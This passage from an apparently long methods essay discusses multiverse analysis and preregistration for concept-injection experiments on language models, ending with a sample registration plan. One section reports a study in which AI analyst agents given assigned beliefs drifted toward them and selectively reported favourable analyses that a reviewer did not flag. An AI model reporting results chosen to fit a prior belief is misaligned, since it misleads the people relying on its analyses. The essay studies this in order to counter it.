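The choice of options can skew a multiverse analysis, whether an experimenter who wants a robust result lists options that hardly differ or a critic adds options that are bound to fail. Taking the options from other published studies is more neutral, but researchers running injection experiments often reuse each other's settings, so agreement between papers may mean only that one group copied another. For example, Lederman and Mahowald took their layers and strengths for Qwen from Neev Parikh's public code for replicating Lindsey's experiment.

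Published methods also leave out what the researchers tried first. The *Latent Introspection* project used about 600 GPU-hours, roughly 20% of them on the experiments in the paper and the rest on preliminary experiments, changes to the conditions and runs that the researchers left out. They deserve credit for disclosing this, since few groups do, but readers can't tell from the hours which alternatives they rejected or why.

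#### Agents that generate analyses

AI agents can now suggest and run alternative analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents real data sets and questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one. Miao and colleagues told some agents that they believed one answer and others that they believed the opposite, and asked them all to analyse the data rigorously.

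The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any true relationship, the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear. In the first round the two sides got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they tried different analyses, and grew again when each agent chose which one to report. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses, so checking them one at a time would not have exposed the bias.

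Miao and colleagues use the same behaviour as a remedy. They pool the analyses of agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, keep those that pass review, and measure how unusual a published result is among them. Their m-value is twice the share of pooled analyses with results at least as extreme as the published one, in the same direction. For the immigration question, the pool held 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of the analyses reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents favour different methods, since only about 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had also used.

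The m-value would need to be interpreted carefully in an injection experiment. If every specification has a different result, the best of 1,920 has an m-value of 2/1,920, or 0.001, by definition. An m-value that low is a good reason not to treat the best result as typical of the model, but it isn't evidence against the claim that the model can sometimes detect an injection.

Giving agents opposing beliefs would carry over well to an injection experiment. One agent could start out believing that models introspect, and another that injections only make them more likely to answer yes. Each could propose prompts, control questions and scoring rules, and the experimenter would run both sets of proposals.

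#### Finding the choices nobody listed

A list drawn up in advance will miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which about a third of 1,120 choices made by AI analysts did not fit the researchers' prepared categories. The paper's system instead extracts each decision from the code and write-up of finished analyses, then groups the decisions that address the same question. It also flags "silent" decisions, which appear in the code but not in the write-up. In an injection experiment, a silent decision might be the exact token at which the injection stops.

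ForkSCOPE leaves a person to make the final decision about which options are acceptable. That person can see which choices account for the most variation but not how any particular option would change the result, so they can't easily reject an option because they dislike its result. Anyone sorting the choices for an injection experiment could work under the same restriction.

#### Showing the alternatives to readers

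A multiverse analysis is of little use if readers remember only its best result. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people the work of an AI data analyst. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several analyses of the same data. People who saw only the extreme result moved their beliefs further towards it, and hardly anyone thought of specific alternatives unprompted. Seeing several analyses brought people's beliefs closer to the median result but took more mental effort. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit.

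For an injection experiment, this suggests reporting two or three other results next to the headline figure, such as *D* at the median setting and at the best setting under a different prompt. The full map can go in an appendix.

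## Preregistration: what it fixes and what it cannot fix

A multiverse analysis reports the results of many defensible analysis choices, while preregistration stops researchers from picking among those choices once they know the results. Before collecting data, they deposit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a public archive, which dates the plan and prevents later changes. Medical researchers adopted the practice before psychologists did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that the US registry of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries.

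In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer this. Under ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a study with a disappointing result, and the researchers can choose not to submit it.

Unlike preregistration, held-out testing, the usual safeguard in machine learning, checks whether a model's performance extends beyond its training examples. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained Gemma 3 27B to report injected concepts. They used 300 nouns for training, 50 for choosing the training settings and 50 for the final test. The trained model detected every injection of the new nouns and named 84.6% of them, so it had not just memorised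 the training concepts.

But the split left other choices open. The untrained model often ignored the required answer format, so the team gave it an extra system prompt and tested it again. They also asked the models about properties of a few injected concepts, such as whether each was a living thing, and decided against a larger test because the trained models seemed no better at answering. Both decisions were reasonable and the team disclosed them, but they depended on results, and a preregistration would have had to settle them beforehand.

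Preregistration can't replace held-out data either. A plan to search 40 cells and report the best one leaves no analysis choices open, but luck will still inflate the best score.

### Why fixing the choices should work

The argument for preregistration starts from Gelman and Loken's point about forking paths:

1. A test has its stated error rate only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like.
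2. Researchers who fix the test before they know anything about the data can't adapt it to the data.
3. So a preregistered test has the error rate it is supposed to have.

In their notation, preregistration turns *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)) into *T*(*y*; *φ*).

Preregistration secures a test's stated error rate only if the researchers knew nothing about the data when they wrote the plan and then followed it. The plan must also allow only one analysis. "We will exclude garbled answers" allows several, because two graders can disagree about which answers are garbled. The statistical assumptions must be roughly right too. Even then, the error rate applies to a statistical hypothesis, such as equal yes rates for two questions, not to the interpretation of a difference between them.

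### What happened in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and in 152 randomly selected ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But the studies were not randomly assigned to a format, and researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

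Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, summarise this and three other comparisons and add their own, from parapsychology:

| Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Mixture of registered reports and preregistrations | 64% | 79% |
| Another such mixture | 48% | 66% |
| Preregistrations that nobody had to review | about 68% | about 68% |
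| Parapsychology preregistrations with compulsory review | 16% | 46.6% |

The comparisons counted hypotheses in different ways, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

The row with no difference comes from *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, in which van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a mean of 960 against 537), but the two groups did not differ significantly in effect sizes or in the share of positive results. The researchers conclude that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant).

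Parapsychology is a good test of preregistration because psychic ability probably doesn't exist, which would make most positive results false. Administrators of the registry that Wiseman and Watt studied review every plan for a confirmatory study, and they asked for changes to nearly all of them. Wiseman and Watt think this review explains why their result differs from the result for unreviewed preregistrations.

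Even so, 16% is more than three times the 5% expected by chance. Some studies may have let participants pick up the answer through their ordinary senses, which preregistration doesn't prevent. Unreported failures could also have raised the figure, since only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

#### Plans that researchers did not follow

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared every paper with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* from February 2015 to November 2017 with its preregistered plans. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which version was final or because basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose. These deviations concerned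 the statistical analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding data in 12.

Some deviations are trivial. One team, for example, reported that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. Claesen and colleagues don't estimate how often a deviation changed a conclusion, so their count shows that readers can't rely on the preregistration badge, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Larger studies found much the same. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added one. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that 15 of 92 published EEG studies with a registered plan followed it fully. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity and, like concept injection, involves many processing choices.

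More detailed templates seem to help. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 studies and found that many plans lacked the detail needed to run the study from them. Researchers who had used more comprehensive templates typically wrote better plans. *Psychological Science* has since stopped awarding its preregistration badge, largely because researchers reported deviations from their plans poorly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*. The journal's editors say they still value preregistration.

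#### A retraction over claims of preregistration

In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that had reported a high replication rate for new findings and presented it as a reason for confidence in preregistration, large samples and similar practices. Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had not set out to measure replicability, and that the researchers had not preregistered their replicability analyses, although they claimed they had. The retraction notice cites the missing preregistration and also says that the researchers chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

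In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. The paper also described its pilot studies as preregistered, but when she searched the project's files, she found only a handful of preregistrations for them. The head of the Center for Open Science, which runs a leading preregistration archive, co-wrote the paper. Even people this committed to preregistration can publish an inaccurate statement about it, so readers of injection studies should check the plan instead of trusting the word "preregistered".

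### A weak test stays weak

In a comment on Hullman's post, Gelman writes that tools like preregistration "don't turn bad science into good science". Hahami and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the problem. Suppose they had predicted, in a preregistration, that an injection at the first layer and highest strength would move the model's answer about injected thoughts towards yes. The prediction would have come true, and would do so again on new trials, but the answers to the control questions moved about as far. If the plan had left out control questions, the result would have led to a false conclusion about self-knowledge.

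Gelman sees an indirect benefit in preregistration. It makes impressive results harder to get from a poor study, so researchers have less reason to run one. A registered report can do more, because a reviewer can ask for a matched control question while it is still easy to add one.

### Models can answer before the plan exists

Human volunteers' answers don't exist until they take part in a study, but anyone can question an open model from the day of its release, when the probability of each answer to a given prompt is already fixed. An experimenter can therefore find a result, register it as a prediction, and confirm it on new trials.

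Preregistration cannot stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing pilot results, because a pilot takes minutes and leaves no public trace. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and found that the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 specifications. Someone who had run them all beforehand could have preregistered one that gave the result they wanted.

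Running new trials doesn't remove the bias from choosing a prompt by its pilot results. Suppose an injection changes the yes rates on the real question and the control question by slightly different amounts under each prompt, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, and the gap between these changes averages zero across prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an experimenter measures the gap accurately for 20 prompts and preregisters the prompt with the largest, that prompt's gap will be about 9 points on average. With 500 new trials per question and yes rates near 20%, that is more than three standard errors from zero, so the preregistered test will usually be significant even though the model has no self-knowledge.

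In Vaccaro's template for preregistering experiments on AI agents, researchers describe the history of their pilots, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. They can lie about this, but the lie would be in a public record that others could compare with their files. The template also allows a staged plan, in which researchers state beforehand how a pilot result will change the design.

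#### Whether cheap experiments need preregistration

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes searching for a result easier. Publishing code that anyone can rerun does not remove this need, since an exact rerun repeats the original choices along with the original result.

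The objection is stronger for open models than Vaccaro allows. A critic can change the prompt or add a control and have an answer the same day, as the critics of several injection studies did. Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can inject anything into Claude. Other researchers can't rerun Lindsey's experiment with a different control question, so they would learn more from a preregistration, though they would still have to take Anthropic's word for what it had tried beforehand.

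#### Rules for data that already exist

Psychologists also preregister analyses of existing data, such as old surveys. On the Open Science Framework's standard preregistration form, researchers state whether the data exist yet, whether anyone has looked at them, and whether they themselves have had access to or analysed them. Researchers who have seen part of the data are expected to say what they know.

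Injection experimenters could adopt the same rule, but it would be harder to check. The keeper of a survey may have a record of who downloaded it and when, but nobody records what an experimenter asks a model on their own computer. But experimenters can always test a model on new concepts and prompts, whereas researchers can't get new respondents from an existing survey.

Vaccaro points to meta-analyses, which combine published results, as a case where registration is widely endorsed even though the data already exist. But Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found that psychologists seldom preregistered meta-analyses, and that those who did so did not disclose most of their deviations from the plan.

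### Preregistered studies of language models

Machine-learning researchers tried something close to registered reports at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. They had their proposals reviewed before running the experiments. The format did not become routine, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still urging conferences to encourage preregistration.

Some recent studies were preregistered. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is a study of models that reason in writing before answering, and its computing cost less than $5. The researchers registered four hypotheses in May 2026 and disclosed in the registration that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. They also set a minimum level of agreement between human raters and an AI judge, and reported that the actual agreement fell below it.

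*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) shows that planned statistical tests can turn out to be unsuitable when researchers don't foresee how a model will answer. Many answers were at the very top or bottom of the scale, so the researchers added other tests and listed the changes. An injection experiment would often have the same problem, since models deny nearly every weak injection.

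*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has the tightest controls. The researchers sealed their test questions until the plan was final. They also recorded each script's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits it. The analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash.

The preregistered study closest to research on models' internals is *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the representations in eight language models with those in 17 vision models. It lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. When a clear trend misses the preregistered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend, so readers can see a near miss without mistaking it for a success.

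None of these studies involves concept injection, and no preregistered injection study seems to exist.

### Substitutes for data that do not exist yet

#### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes developing a study on current models, registering it, and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researchers can't have tuned their choices to that model.

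The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written scientific reviews from 2020. The researchers assume it wrote none of them. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in people's food diaries had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a false effect whenever the rate of the "desired" answer crossed a threshold. The false effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered a test of their own six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven false effects on the previous model did not carry over to Grok 4.20.

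These results are less reassuring than they look. In the diary task, the threshold was 53 answers out of 100 for the later day, which a model guessing at random would reach 31% of the time. Of the 184 usable results in the paper's table, 44 (24%) reached it. If a false effect on one model had no bearing on the next model's result, 76% of the effects would disappear, and 73% did. So the diary task mostly shows that one lucky result doesn't make another more likely, which new trials on the same model would also have shown.

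The results from the reviews are more worrying for injection studies. Four of the six false effects that carried over to a new model came from prompts that asked about ten reviews at a time. Different models seem to share this side effect of the prompt. They could also share a tendency to answer yes under injection, so repeating a study on a new model does not replace a matched control.

The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, but those were closed chat models, and outsiders can't inject anything into them. An injection study would have to wait for an open model and would need a rule for choosing the injection layer and strength for that model.

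#### Sealed prompts, logs and a second team

A third party could write the final prompts and control questions and keep them secret until the experimenters have registered their plan. Publishing a hash of the file at the start would prove that nobody had changed it. Keeping the concepts secret offers less protection, because an experimenter can test every common noun in advance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* came close to doing this.

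If all the experiments run on a shared server that logs every prompt and setting, readers can see how many pilot versions came before the registered one. An experimenter can avoid the log by using a second computer, so it protects mainly against forgetting and self-deception.

A second team could also run the confirmation, which takes little computing for an open model. That team wouldn't know which prompts had looked promising, and it could include someone who expects the result to fail and so has a reason to look for the control question most likely to expose a side effect. This arrangement comes closest to the review that seems to have helped in parapsychology.

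### A sample registration

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering in two steps. Researchers first register how they will develop and validate their measure, then add the final protocol before the main experiment. The example below is a second-step registration for an experiment that tests whether a model can detect an injected concept.

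| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Earlier work | List every prompt and model tried so far, and publish all the outputs. |
| Model | Use the first open-weight chat model with 20 to 80 billion parameters that Alibaba, Google or Meta releases after registration. Skip it if over 5% of its answers in sham runs are unusable. |
| Estimand | Yes rate for the question about injected thoughts minus the yes rate for a matched control question, under the same injection. Average over common English nouns and three sealed prompts. |
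| Duration | End the injection before the question begins. |
| Calibration rule | Use 50 nouns and three public prompts, with one prompt per noun. Try eight evenly spaced layers and five strengths from 0.25 to 4 times the typical activation length. Choose the largest difference among settings with at least 90% usable answers. In a tie, take the weaker strength, then the earlier layer. |
| Confirmation set | A third party draws 200 other nouns at random from a published list. Run each noun once with each sealed prompt and question. |
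| Control questions | For each prompt, start with 30 candidates. Keep the one whose gap between the yes and no logits, without an injection, is closest to the real question's. Drop the prompt if the gaps differ by more than 0.1 logits. Stop if fewer than two sealed prompts remain. |
| Other controls | Do 300 sham runs for each sealed prompt and question. Put random vectors through their own calibration and confirmation. |
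| Known positive | Train a copy of the model to report injections, then weaken the training until it detects about 10% of them. Run the same confirmation test on it. |
| Exclusions | Exclude nothing and count garbled answers as no. Also report the result without them. Draw no conclusion if over 10% of the answers to either question are garbled. |
| Grader | Use one named model version with fixed instructions. Hide the concept and whether there was an injection. Two people also grade 200 answers. If the grader's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.7, people grade all the answers. |
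| Result for the claim | The 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above 5 percentage points. |
| Result against the claim | The interval lies entirely below 5 points, and the known positive passes the test. |
| No decision | Any other result. |

The limit is 5 points because a mismatch of 0.1 logits between the two questions can by itself produce a gap of up to 2.5 points. The experimenters calculate the interval by resampling whole nouns, since answers about the same noun are not independent. Suppose the true yes rates are 20% and 5%, and the differences for one noun correlate at 0.3 between prompts. The interval will then be about 15 ± 5 points, which supports the claim. If both rates are 5%, it will be about 0 ± 3, which counts against the claim. A true difference of 7 points would probably leave the claim undecided.

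If the random vectors also pass, the experimenters can't claim that the model detects concepts in particular. A result against the claim would apply only to this model, these prompts and this kind of injection. It could also occur if the model noticed the injection but mistook it for the event in the control question.

Not counting the trained copy, the design needs about 12,200 runs, a fifth of the number in Lederman and Mahowald's main sweep on Qwen. The experimenters could add a small multiverse analysis as a secondary result. Linde and colleagues advise preregistering which combinations such an analysis will include, because choosing them afterwards would be another forking path.

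The final paper should list each commitment beside what the experimenters did. Someone outside the team should check that list against the registration before publication, because the psychologists left many of their deviations out of their papers.
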